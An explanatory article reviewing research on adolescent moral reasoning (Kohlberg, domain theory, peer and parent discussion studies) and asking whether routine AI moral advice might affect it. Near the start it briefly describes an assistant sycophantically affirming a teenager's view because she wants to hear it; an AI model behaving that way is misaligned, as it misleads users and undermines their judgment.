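# Could Routine AI Moral Advice Alter How Adolescents Develop Moral Judgment?

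## What is moral judgment, and how does it change in adolescence?

Moral judgment is deciding what is right, wrong, fair or owed in a particular case. Moral reasoning is giving and weighing reasons to reach or defend that decision. Psychologists have studied how both change with age since Jean Piaget published *The Moral Judgment of the Child* in 1932, and much of the change they describe happens in adolescence, roughly from ages 11 to 18. Adolescents have usually taken quarrels, broken promises and questions of blame to friends and adults, or worked them out alone. Some now take them to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Routine AI moral advice means regularly asking an assistant what one ought to do, or who was in the wrong, in everyday life. So far there is only indirect evidence on whether this could alter how adolescents learn to judge. That evidence comes from research on how moral judgment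 matures and experiments on how advice affects the people who take it, so any conclusion about teenagers who consult an assistant for years is an inference.

In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old learns that a close friend cheated in an exam and that the school is blaming another pupil, whom she hardly knows. She describes the situation to an AI assistant and asks what to do.

Her moral judgment is the decision she reaches, for example that the friend has to own up, and her moral reasoning is why she reaches it. The same decision can rest on different reasons, such as fear that someone will find out she knew, or a belief that nobody should be punished for another person's act. Whether she acts on her judgment is a separate question. In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg reported a survey of American adults about a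 man who steals a drug for his dying wife. Three quarters called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it themselves. Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley write in *Moral Cognition in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood* that the correlation between moral judgment and moral behaviour is often modest.

In the line of research from Piaget through Kohlberg, "development" refers mainly to changes in moral reasoning. An eight-year-old and a sixteen-year-old may reach the same judgment, and these researchers study how their reasons for it differ. *Origins and Development of Morality* (Killen and Smetana, 2015) sets out other definitions of morality, based on empathy, conscience or a person's sense of identity. Psychologists who use those definitions measure other things.

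The assistant could answer the girl in several ways. It could give a verdict, which is a direct answer to the moral question, with or without reasons. It could tell her that she is right to protect her friend because that seems to be what she wants to hear. This would be an example of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's view or conduct regardless of its merits. It could use Socratic prompting, asking questions that make her state, test and revise her own view. Or it could offer scaffolding, which is help fitted to what a learner cannot yet do alone and withdrawn as the learner improves. Which of these would matter for her development depends on what development consists of, and psychologists have given several accounts of it.

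### From rules on authority to reasons of one's own

Piaget studied children playing marbles and asked them about the rules. The overview *Moral Development and Education* describes two of his interviews. Ben, aged ten, rejected a rule that another child had made up: "It's a wrong rule because it's outside of the rules." Vua, aged thirteen, considered a new rule and found it "just as fair because the marbles are far apart", meaning that it left the game equally difficult. Ben takes the existing rules as given, while Vua judges rules by whether they are fair and can therefore accept a new one.

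Piaget called the early outlook heteronomous (taking rules from an authority) and the later one autonomous. He found a matching change in how children assign blame. He told children about a boy who broke fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another who broke one while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he had broken more cups, while older children considered what each boy was trying to do. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) places these shifts between ages ten and twelve, while Killen and Smetana put Piaget's autonomy at eight to ten.

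His explanation matters more here than the exact age. Adults have power over children and can hand down rules, but children have no such power over each other. A group of children that wants to keep playing therefore has to find rules everyone accepts, which teaches them what rules are for. Later research has corrected him on two points. Killen and Smetana report that even young children understand why some acts are wrong regardless of what an authority says, and that interactions between adults and children can be mutual as well as one-sided.

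Kohlberg extended this work to adolescents. He began with 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, and told them about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that cost him $200 to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. The boys were asked whether he should have done so. Kohlberg could learn little from a yes or no, so the interviewer asked further questions about their reasons. From these reasons, Kohlberg identified six stages of moral judgment, grouped into three levels.

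At the preconventional level, people judge right and wrong by punishment or by what serves the person acting. One boy thought the answer depended on whether Heinz wanted to keep his wife, since a husband who would rather have a younger, prettier one had no need to steal. At the conventional level, people appeal to what a good person or an orderly society expects. Don, aged 13, said, "It was really the druggist's fault, he was unfair", and thought that anyone who loved his wife would do as Heinz did. At the postconventional level, people look beyond existing law and ask what any good society ought to protect. Crain's sample answer is "Life is more important than property." Someone at any of the three levels could tell the girl in the exam case to speak up, but for different reasons: she will be in trouble if it comes out that she knew, decent people do not let others take the blame, or no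 one could accept rules under which an innocent person is punished for someone else's cheating.

Kohlberg's group followed 58 boys for 20 years and published the results as *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). According to Macmillan's summary of the data, *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, preconventional reasoning fell sharply in early adolescence. Reasoning from personal relationships (stage 3) rose and then fell, while reasoning from the needs of the social order (stage 4) rose steadily into adulthood. Little stage 5 reasoning appeared at any age. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6, reasoning from universal principles, because he found so few people who consistently reasoned that way.

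Kohlberg held that people move through the stages when someone challenges their view and they have to find a better one, and when they have to see a matter from another person's position. He did not think the stages came from physical growth or teaching. Researchers have tested how pupils are affected by transactive discussion, in which each speaker restates, extends or criticises the other's reasoning. Kohlberg thought this kind of discussion works best where nobody feels pressed to conform to an authority.

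### Scoring reasons with a questionnaire

Interviews are slow and need trained scorers. In the 1970s the American psychologist James Rest devised a written alternative, the Defining Issues Test, which many later studies use. The respondent reads a dilemma such as Heinz's, says what the character should do, and then sees twelve questions that someone might consider relevant. One question might be whether a community has to uphold its laws, another whether a loving husband would naturally steal, and another what values should govern how people treat one another. The respondent rates the importance of each question and then ranks the top four, which earn four, three, two and one points in order.

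The best-known result is the P score, where P stands for "principled". It is the share of all points that goes to questions expressing postconventional reasoning. If such questions take first and third place in one story, they earn 4 + 2 = 6 of its 10 points. The original test has six stories, so

P = 100 × (points given to postconventional questions) ÷ 60.

The respondent's opinion on whether Heinz should steal does not affect the score. Some of the questions sound impressive but are meaningless, and researchers discard the answers of people who rank too many of these highly.

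The test shows which reasons a person picks out as important. Picking out reasons is easier than producing them unprompted. This difference could matter when measuring the effects of AI advice, because an adolescent who read an assistant's well-made reasons every day might learn to recognise good reasons well before she could produce any herself.

Evidence is mixed on whether the stages form an ordered sequence. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students sort statements typical of the different stages by sophistication. The resulting order matched the one Kohlberg's theory predicts. But Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, gave the Defining Issues Test to 234 people in three age groups and found no clear ordering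 of the stages. People may well agree on which reasons are better without having moved through the stages one at a time.

### Moral, conventional and personal matters

Elliot Turiel originally set out to explain how people move from stage 4 to stage 5, when, according to Kohlberg, they finally separate morality from the conventions of their society. He and his colleagues found that children as young as four already make this distinction. In one interview, a four-year-old girl who has just seen a boy hit another child too hard says that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." Asked about some noisy children, she says the noise would be all right if there were no rule against it.

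Social domain theory, which grew out of such findings, holds that people think about social life in at least three ways, each with its own course of development. Moral matters concern harm, fairness and rights, and a moral wrong is wrong even if no rule forbids it. Conventional matters, such as forms of address, depend on rules that a group could change. Personal matters, such as the choice of friends, are up to the individual. Real situations mix the three. In the exam case, the harm to the accused pupil is a moral matter, the school's procedure for reporting cheats is largely conventional, and whom the girl keeps as a friend is personal. To answer well, she has to recognize all three and weigh them against one another. Domain theorists call this skill coordination and regard it as much of what develops in adolescence.

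Larry Nucci and Turiel tested it by interviewing American children aged 7–8, 10–11, 13–14 and 16–17 about stories involving hitting, helping an injured child, and money (*Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, 2009). In the money story, a boy or girl is $10 short for an outing with friends when another passenger on a bus drops a $10 bill without noticing. The question is whether the finder may keep it. Most of the youngest children said no, because that is stealing. Many of the 13- and 14-year-olds thought the finder had a right to the money. One boy said, "It's in nowhere land. And it's his, he found it", and another said it was a free country. Most of the 16- and 17-year-olds said no, as the youngest had, but they also acknowledged the case for keeping the money. One 17-year-old granted that this was unlike breaking into a house but still concluded, "This is taking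 something from someone, so she does not have a choice."

The share choosing the moral option falls and then rises with age, in a U shape. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the American work, 20% of eight-year-olds thought that one had a right to keep the money, compared with 23% at eleven, 49% at fourteen and 15% at sixteen. The helping story gave a similar curve when helping involved a sacrifice, with 14-year-olds less than half as likely as 8- or 16-year-olds to say that one was obliged to help.

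Nucci and Turiel do not consider the dip a step backwards, because early adolescents notice more than younger children do, including that nobody took the money from anyone's pocket. Early adolescents are also expanding what they consider a matter of personal choice, and they tend to confuse being free to choose with having a moral right. They have not become selfish, since nearly everyone at every age returned the money when the passenger who dropped it had a disability. Participants of every age also condemned unprovoked hitting. *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education to address inequity* (Nucci, 2016) divides the pattern into three levels: straightforward morality at about 8 to 10, uncoordinated morality at 12 to 14, and coordinated morality at 15 to 17. It also cites Turiel's earlier finding that many adolescents aged 12 to 14 see conventions as nothing but the dictates of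 authority. That may explain why a junior high school teacher once complained to Kohlberg that she brought up cheating ten times a year and her pupils still argued that it was all right.

The interviews compared different children at each age, so the U shows how age groups differ, not how individual children change. Support from outside the United States is partial. Ye and colleagues turned the stories into a questionnaire for 605 Chinese pupils aged 11 to 17 in grades seven to nine. Ninth-graders were more willing than younger pupils to claim a right to keep the money or to withhold help, which fits the downward part of the U. But the trend was the opposite for hitting, and large majorities in every grade rejected keeping the money. The study included nobody above ninth grade, so it could not have found a later recovery.

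The American curve turns upward at about age fifteen, but it shows an average and is based on stories about dropped money and hurt children. Neither study covered loyalty to a friend who has cheated.

### Whose morality, and how much of it is reasoning?

Kohlberg based his stages on interviews with boys from one American city and claimed they apply everywhere. Many critics have found his theory too narrow. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* traces the stage theories to a liberal and individualistic view of morality, in which justice and rights rank above duties to family or social harmony. If the critics are right, a girl who puts loyalty to her friend first may be reasoning maturely by her community's standards and still get a low score.

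Defenders point to a review of 75 studies in 23 countries, which *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* cites for the conclusion that the first four stages may be universal. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't cover the postconventional level, to which the claim about justice and rights mainly applies. Domain theory is less open to the criticism because it doesn't rank cultures' ideals and is concerned only with whether people distinguish harm from custom. Its critics can still ask where each society draws that line. Most of the Chinese pupils thought people have a right not to help someone in distress, even though they judged it wrong not to help. Ye and colleagues connect this with reports of people who pretend to need help to extort money from whoever stops.

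In 2001, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt raised a deeper objection, arguing that people usually make moral judgments by quick, emotional intuition and find reasons to defend them afterwards. His evidence includes people who condemn a harmless but disgusting act, such as a family eating its dead dog, and continue to condemn it after they run out of reasons. If he is right, Kohlberg's interviews and Rest's questionnaire measure how well people justify judgments they have already made.

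Killen and Smetana reply that the direct evidence is limited and relies on bizarre cases, that there is even less data from children, and that the theory does little to explain people's hard deliberation over difficult choices. They also cite Turiel's suggestion that a judgment which looks automatic in an adult may once have been slow, and may have become a habit because the person argued it through as a child. This is plausible, but no one has followed a judgment from childhood argument to adult reflex. Killen and Smetana work within domain theory, so they are not neutral. The dispute remains open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that researchers who study children and youth mostly give reasoning a central role, while leading researchers on infants and on adults treat it as peripheral.

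### What could go missing if advice replaced practice

None of these theories was developed with AI advice in mind, so their implications for it are inferences. Piaget valued settling terms with equals. An assistant's verdict comes from outside, much like a parent's rule, and the girl can accept it without facing her friend or the accused pupil. Kohlberg would look for whether her view is challenged and whether she has to take someone else's position. An assistant can provide some of this if it argues or asks questions, but not if it only gives a verdict. A bare verdict may also tempt her into moral deference, which means adopting a judgment because an adviser holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it.

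Domain theory raises the most specific worry. Adolescents of 12 to 14 notice moral complications that they cannot yet coordinate, and leaving the coordination to an assistant would be cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce mental work. An adult who does this may risk deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, but a thirteen-year-old may never acquire the ability. This failure would be hard to detect from the adolescents' answers alone. Good advice would presumably lead more fourteen-year-olds to return the money, which would flatten the dip in the U-shaped pattern, but eight-year-olds also return the money, for simpler reasons. A researcher would have to ask adolescents to explain their judgment of a new case, without the assistant, to find out whether their coordination had improved.

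Nucci also argues that even a principled person cannot work out alone what is fair to others, because people reliably miss some of what matters to those in a different position. For example, men who try to design a fair world for women without asking them will get it wrong. In the exam case, the assistant has only the girl's description, and no improvement in its advice would make up for not hearing from the pupil who is taking the blame.

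If Haidt is right, a girl who relies on an assistant for moral advice loses less, because private reasoning contributes little to moral judgment. But Haidt also thought that people change one another's intuitions by talking, and an assistant that replaced those conversations would take over some of that influence. If Turiel is right that intuitions are partly old deliberations turned into habit, a girl who deliberated less at fifteen might notice no difference at the time but judge less well at thirty when she has to decide quickly.

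## How do argument with peers and questioning by adults develop moral reasoning?

Suppose the girl in the exam case talks to a classmate before she asks an assistant. She says she will keep quiet, because friends do not report each other. Her classmate asks whether she would want everyone to keep quiet if the school were blaming her. The girl says that would be different, because she did nothing. The classmate points out that the person the school is blaming did nothing either. The girl has to drop her rule or change it. She might decide that loyalty means keeping a friend's secrets unless someone else would be punished for what the friend did.

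Researchers who follow Piaget and Kohlberg think that moral reasoning grows through exchanges like this hypothetical one. The girls are equals, so neither can end the disagreement by pulling rank, and if they want to agree, each has to answer the other's reasons. The classmate brings up a person the girl had left out, so an answer that satisfies them both has to take account of that person as well as the friend. A child who disagrees with a parent can give in without working through the reasons on either side.

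The discussion is transactive because each speaker works on the other's reasoning. *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980) describes a manual that Berkowitz and the psychologist John Gibbs wrote for identifying eighteen kinds of transactive remarks in transcripts. Some only describe the other person's reasoning, such as a paraphrase, and some only ask for more of it, such as "Why?" Most test or change the reasoning. A speaker might point out a contradiction, combine two positions, or extend the other person's rule to a case that person would reject, as the classmate does. "I understand what you mean" does not count, since anyone can say it without having understood.

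The manual's examples come from American undergraduates. In one, a student argues that Heinz does no moral wrong by stealing if he feels it is the best thing to do, because morals and laws are different. His partner asks about someone who thinks it best to climb a campus building and shoot everyone wearing a hat, and the first student has to deal with that counterexample. In another, about mercy killing, one student remarks that laws are supposed to help people. The other agrees, calls this "a nice way to put it", and says no more about it, so the conversation stays friendlier but neither student has to reconsider anything.

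Psychologists disagree about why an objection should lead to better reasoning. Turiel thought people change when their reasoning fails on a problem and they notice the flaw. Rest thought people can follow and prefer reasoning somewhat better than their own, so the conflict is between the reasoning they produce and the reasoning they already recognize as better. If Rest is right, hearing good reasons might help even someone who never argues. But Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, cites earlier experiments, most of them with adults, in which arguing had a larger effect. Pairs who debated a dilemma until they agreed changed more than people who listened to moral arguments. Groups that had to reach a consensus changed more than groups with no such goal or people who thought about the dilemma alone. An adolescent who reads an AI assistant's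 reasons without replying is in much the same position as the listeners, though none of those experiments involved an assistant.

### Debates in class and in pairs

Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tested the idea with a Sunday school class of about 11- and 12-year-olds. He gave them dilemmas to argue over, let them do much of the talking, and encouraged arguments one stage above those most of the class used. In one discussion that Crain retells, the class considered a Mr. Jones who has to get his badly injured son to hospital. A stranger refuses to lend his car because he has an appointment, so Mr. Jones takes it by force. One pupil thought the stranger could face a murder charge if the boy died. Another pointed out that the stranger had broken no law. The first pupil still felt that the refusal was wrong but could not explain how. Blatt then told the pupil that it was morally wrong but not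 legally wrong.

Crain thinks Blatt may have deprived the pupil of the chance to work this out himself, and that a question might have been better. He also thinks the pupil could fully appreciate the answer because he had been struggling to find one. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that the timing of an answer could matter. Someone who asks an assistant as soon as a problem comes up gets an answer before trying to work one out.

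In one of Blatt's studies, over half the pupils moved up a full stage in twelve weeks. According to Crain, later attempts produced smaller gains, usually a third of a stage or less, although pupils who held discussions still gained more than those who did not. For *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (1977), Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues had ordinary teachers lead the discussions and observed them over a school year. Pupils' reasoning advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others. The number of discussions a class held was one of three factors associated with change.

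*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schläfli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies of moral education programmes that used Rest's questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. Programmes based on discussing dilemmas had an average effect of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about its 66th percentile. Academic courses had an effect of 0.09. Across all types of programme, the effect was 0.22 for junior high school pupils, 0.23 for senior high school pupils and 0.61 for adults. Discussion therefore seems to help, but programmes have done less for adolescents than for adults. The gains were also limited to picking out good reasons, since the test doesn't ask people to produce their own.

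Another weakness of classroom studies is that a teacher who encourages higher-stage arguments may be teaching pupils what to say, or gently pressuring them. Berkowitz, Gibbs and John Broughton therefore left pairs of undergraduates alone with a dilemma and a tape recorder. In a pilot study, seven pairs of men talked for 45 minutes each, and their reasoning did not advance significantly. The researchers also searched the transcripts for signs of inner conflict, such as confusion and self-contradiction. Theorists had said that this conflict drives development, but nobody else had looked for it directly. The signs made up only about 4% of what the students said.

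In the larger main study, thirty-one pairs of students completed five 45-minute discussions, one every week or two, and twenty other students had none. Two weeks after the last session, the researchers interviewed everyone again and scored their reasoning on a scale where one stage equals 100 points. Students whose partner had started a third of a stage above them gained about 30 points. Those whose partner had started at the same stage gained 11, those whose partner had started two-thirds of a stage to a full stage ahead gained 13, and those who had no discussions gained 7. Berkowitz suggests that people take in new reasoning more easily when it overlaps with their own. Blatt had aimed a full stage above the students, a convention that *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* singles out as particularly controversial. If the finding also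 holds for younger people, a friend who is slightly ahead could be more useful than someone who is far ahead, as an assistant that gives every user the same polished answer would often be.

Berkowitz and Gibbs then compared pairs in which someone had advanced with pairs in which nobody had. In their first comparison, 32% of the remarks in a pair that advanced were transactive, against 6% in a pair that did not. By the time Berkowitz wrote, they had scored about a third of the sample and had used the manual to correctly separate all six advancing pairs from the five others. But they had developed the manual by looking for features that distinguished the two groups in transcripts from this same study, so a good fit was likely, and a fair test needed new people. Early results also suggested that remarks that tested or changed a partner's view mattered more than paraphrases of it, which predicted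 growth poorly.

All these students were in college, and Berkowitz guessed that many kinds of transactive remark require some capacity for formal reasoning, which Piaget thought began to develop at about age eleven or twelve. Younger adolescents might therefore need help to argue this way. People can be trained to do it, but a traditional course for undergraduate peer counsellors that Berkowitz studied increased only how often they described the other person's thinking, not how often they tested it.

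### Children with their friends and their mothers

Piaget's claim was about equals, so the natural test is to compare how children reason with a friend and with a parent. In *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults*, Kruger and Tomasello (1986) studied 48 girls aged 7 and 11, who discussed moral dilemmas with either a girl of their own age or their mother. A larger share of the girls' remarks was transactive, meaning that it engaged with their own or their partner's reasoning, when they talked to another girl. With friends, they more often volunteered such remarks and commented on the other person's logic. With their mothers, they more often clarified their own ideas when asked. In *Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas*, Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2019) found a similar difference among 72 German children aged 4 and 6, who had to divide five gemstones between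 a character who kept a promise and one who broke it to help somebody. The children opposed their partner and gave reasons for their own views more often with another child than with their mother.

Neither study measured whether the talk improved the children's reasoning afterwards, but Kruger did in a study of 48 girls aged 7 to 10. She randomly paired each girl with either a friend or her mother and visited the pair once, at the girl's home. Each girl first answered questions alone about a story on fair sharing. The pair then discussed two more stories in private until they agreed on the best solution to each, and the girl answered questions about a final story alone. Kruger scored the girls' reasons on a scale with steps 10 points apart. At the lowest scored step, a child might say that she shares with Sally because they are both girls.

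The two groups started out about equal. Girls who talked with a friend went from an average of 32.8 points to 35.3, and girls who talked with their mother went from 32.0 to 32.5. The final difference, less than a third of a step, was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, it would have been right at the usual threshold. The study had no group that skipped the discussion, so it does not show how much even the friends' discussions helped. Kruger tested the girls immediately afterwards, so it also does not show how long the benefit lasted.

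In the recordings, the girls made about the same proportion of transactive remarks whether they were paired with a friend or with their mother. But they commented on the other person's ideas in 12% of their turns with a friend, compared with 3% with their mother. The mothers asked many more questions about the girls' ideas than the friends did. Kruger called this pattern, in which the partner asks and the child explains, the "Socratic" style. The amount of it a pair used had almost no relation to the girl's later score.

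Girls who talked with their mother did better if the two commented on each other's ideas (a correlation of 0.60). These girls were willing to criticise an adult's thinking as they might a friend's. Among girls who talked with a friend, those who asked the questions themselves tended to do better, and those whose friend kept explaining her own ideas did worse. Kruger concluded that the girls benefited from reasoning actively and that friends simply gave them more opportunity to do it.

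This conclusion fits the data, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only 24 pairs in each group, and Kruger defined the styles after she had seen which remarks correlated with the scores. The girls were also not yet adolescents. A fifteen-year-old may find it much easier than an eight-year-old to contradict her mother, so the advantage of friends could be smaller in adolescence. Kruger also notes that in other experiments on planning tasks, children learned more from adults than from other children.

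### Questions from parents over two years

Walker and Taylor (1991) seem at first to contradict Kruger. They recorded families with children aged about 7 to 16 discussing moral problems, and measured the children's reasoning again two years later. According to the summary by Berkowitz (1991) in *Talking Good*, three features of the parents' talk together best predicted which children had advanced: Socratic questions, support, and reasoning at a higher stage than the child's. Each family had discussed a hypothetical problem and a real one that the child had raised, and the discussion of the real problem was the better predictor.

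Children's moral reasoning developed most when their parents restated what the children had said, not when parents competitively picked apart their arguments, which seemed to help undergraduates. *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026) also cites Walker's studies as finding that children develop less when their discussion partners limit their autonomy, for example by lecturing them.

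The mothers in Kruger's study also asked many questions, without visible benefit, but her definition of Socratic dialogue was narrower. She counted only the mother's questions and the child's answers, in a single session about two made-up stories. The successful parents in Walker and Taylor's study also gave support and better reasons, and had presumably talked to their children this way for years. Kruger allowed that Socratic dialogue might work over a longer period. Together, the two studies suggest that asking a series of questions does not help much by itself, which matters for any assistant that tries to help that way.

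Paraphrasing may also have a different effect when it comes from a parent rather than a peer. A peer who repeats a child's view leaves the disagreement unchanged, but a parent who does so shows the child that her view has been heard. A parent who attacks the view can end the conversation, because the child depends on the parent and may hear the criticism as disapproval. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

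There is less evidence about adolescents. Berkowitz reports that Sally Powers, who recorded adolescents with their parents, found that transactive talk overall was only weakly linked to the adolescents' stage of reasoning. The most advanced adolescents came from families that listened, encouraged one another and shared their opinions. Powers used only some of the categories in the manual, so she may have missed part of the pattern. In *Parent and peer contexts for children's moral reasoning development*, Walker et al. (2000) recorded 60 children in late childhood and mid-adolescence, each with a parent and with a friend, and then followed them for four years. Both kinds of conversation predicted how fast the children developed, but in rather different ways. *Parenting Style and the Development of Moral Reasoning* draws on two studies to argue that emotion matters as well as logic in family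 conversations, and that researchers should pay more attention to real dilemmas.

These findings do not show that the conversations caused the growth. Parents who reason at higher stages also tend to be more supportive and more open in discussion, so their children might have advanced anyway. A thoughtful child may also prompt her parents to ask better questions. Following families for two or four years shows which came first but does not rule out these explanations. Better evidence comes from three older studies that trained parents to discuss moral issues more openly, one of which involved eleven-year-olds and their mothers. Berkowitz reports that the training accelerated the children's reasoning, but he concedes that the studies give little idea which part of the new conversations helped.

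The evidence is mixed. Several studies linked more mature moral reasoning to parents who explain their discipline instead of simply imposing it. A study by G. B. Peterson found no such link among adolescents, but those whose families supported them and discussed moral issues at length reasoned at higher stages.

### A year of arguing about books

The trial by Gasser and colleagues is much larger than any of these studies and assigned classes at random. It involved 704 Swiss fourth and fifth graders in 41 classes, with an average age of 10.3. Half the classes had their usual language lessons for a school year. In the other half, children had nine short lessons on asking open questions, giving reasons and answering other people's arguments. They then read up to four books about children who exclude others and discussed them in small groups.

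The teachers stayed in the discussions throughout but learned to give up much of their control. They asked for reasons, encouraged children to respond to one another, and were supposed to play devil's advocate when a group moralised too quickly. They had two half-days of training and up to four coaching sessions, and held about nine discussions each. Unlike Kruger's study, in which children talked without an adult, these discussions had a teacher's support while the children did most of the arguing.

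At the start, middle and end of the year, every child read a new story about a conflict between fairness and loyalty. In one, a child has promised to show a newcomer around at break, but friends insist that they need the child for their football team. The children had ten minutes to write down, alone, what the main character should do before the group discussed the story. The essays therefore show how a child reasoned about an unfamiliar case without help.

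By the end of the year, a child in the programme used about 80 more words in a fifteen-minute discussion than at the start, compared with 16 more in the other classes. Children in the programme also built on one another's remarks nearly three more times per discussion and made fewer claims without reasons, while the other classes barely changed. Open challenges remained uncommon even in the programme, at well under one per child.

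The essays improved less. Moral reasons, such as the newcomer's feelings or the promise to him, rose from an average of 0.36 to 0.68 per essay in the programme and from 0.40 to 0.46 outside it. Gasser and colleagues also recorded whether each essay gave no reasons, reasons of one kind (moral or group-based), or both kinds.

| Reasons in the essay | Programme, start | Programme, end | Usual lessons, start | Usual lessons, end |
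|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 60% | 50% |
| Moral or group-based only | 34% | 54% | 35% | 41% |
| Both kinds | 4% | 11% | 6% | 9% |

Most of the gain came from children who had given no reason before and now gave one. Essays that considered both fairness and loyalty were still rare. Considering both is the skill closest to coordination, which according to Nucci and Turiel develops mainly in the mid-teens, so ten-year-olds may have been too young for a larger gain. The format of the lessons may also have mattered. Gasser and colleagues point to a programme by Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell in which adolescents practised anticipating and rebutting opposing arguments, and moved further towards essays that combined several perspectives.

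Random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused the improvement, but does not show which part of it did. Classes got the lessons, books, coached teachers and discussions together, and the comparison classes got no extra attention. Some children may have written more moral reasons because they had worked out what the adults wanted to read. Two of the researchers trained the teachers, and nobody tested the children again after the year ended. Most of the improvement in discussions came in the first half of the year, soon after the short lessons on how to argue. The later months of practice added little, which weakens the idea that children get better at arguing just by practising.

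### When friends agree with each other

Friends can also reinforce each other's poor moral judgments. Kohlberg's theory held that people do not fall back to an earlier stage, and researchers in this tradition mostly looked for what moves people forward. But argument between peers develops moral reasoning only if somebody objects. In the American interviews about the dropped $10, about half of the fourteen-year-olds sided with the finder. Two fourteen-year-olds picked at random from those interviewed would have about a one in four chance of both holding this view, and friends probably agree more often than strangers do. Their conversation could make both surer without either having to consider the passenger who lost the money. A parent could raise the missing objection, and so could an assistant, if it did not simply agree with them.

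Loyalty makes objecting harder. Gasser and colleagues cite research showing that as children get older, they better understand how disloyalty threatens a group and give more weight to the consequences for themselves. In their own trial, fifth graders mentioned loyalty and the risk of losing friends more often than fourth graders, and such reasons became more common in all classes over the year. In the exam case, every friend the girl asks might tell her to keep quiet, and arguing back could strain those friendships.

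There is some evidence that practice in disagreeing helps adolescents resist peer pressure. Gasser and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Joseph Allen and others, in which adolescents who could disagree with a close friend and stay on good terms were less susceptible to negative peer influence. The study was not an experiment, so adolescents who were already more independent may simply have been better at disagreeing. Still, it comes closer to measuring behavior than the discussion studies, which scored what people said or wrote about a dilemma. The Swiss children, for example, learned to give better reasons for keeping a promise to a newcomer, but the researchers didn't check whether they kept such promises.

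## What do responsibility and reflection on one's own wrongs add?

A written dilemma based on the exam case would include everything pupils needed to know. A girl who faces the situation in real life may not be sure what she saw, or whether her friend plans to own up. Whatever she decides, she will sit in class with both of them the next day.

Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, argue that research on invented dilemmas misses much of what children face in real conflicts. A typical test story states that Tommy pushed Amy off the swing on purpose. On a real playground, children have to work out whether a push was deliberate, and often they are the one who pushed or the one who fell. In earlier studies that Wainryb and her co-authors review, children who judged real incidents at their schools still condemned harm and unfairness, but had more trouble explaining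 why. Adolescents and adults tended to reason at a slightly lower stage about real conflicts than about invented ones. Skill at reasoning about invented dilemmas therefore seems to carry over to real conflicts, but not fully.

### How closely conduct follows reasoning

People also fail to do what they judge right. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, pooled 151 studies spanning 71 years on how moral development relates to conduct. The correlation was above 0.20 for altruism, resisting pressure to conform and real-life behaviour, but lower for honesty, which matters most in the exam case. A correlation of 0.20 is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average reasoning would also behave better than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

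Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the link between moral reasoning and behaviour medium in size and conclude that promoting moral reasoning is a sound way to improve behaviour. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because supportive families, for example, might produce both better reasoning and better behaviour. A more direct test is to improve people's reasoning and see whether their behaviour also improves.

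In *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior*, Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2023) combined experiments and quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) on moral development programmes for young offenders. Programmes aimed at moral judgment improved it by 0.39 standard deviations, about as much as the dilemma discussions that Schläfli, Rest and Thoma reviewed. Their effect on reoffending was 0.03 and not statistically significant. Reoffending is a crude measure that also depends on friends, money and policing, and young offenders are not typical adolescents. Still, given this result, it is risky to assume that a teenager who picks up better reasons from a classmate or an AI assistant will act on them.

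### Moral identity

Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo built their collection on a 1980 review by the psychologist Augusto Blasi, who later proposed how moral judgment leads to action. The girl in the exam case might conclude that somebody should tell the school without concluding that she should. Even if she accepts that it is up to her, she may do nothing unless keeping quiet would clash with the kind of person she wants to be. Blasi and his successors developed the idea of moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's sense of who they are. Killen and Smetana connect it with personal responsibility and with a person realising that her integrity depends on whether she acts on her judgment.

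If Blasi is right, moral identity should predict conduct better than reasoning does. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22, almost the same as the figure for reasoning. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports found higher correlations. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do. Moral identity might still help predict conduct when combined with reasoning, if the two matter for different people or on different occasions. Testing this would require measuring both in the same people rather than comparing two separate averages.

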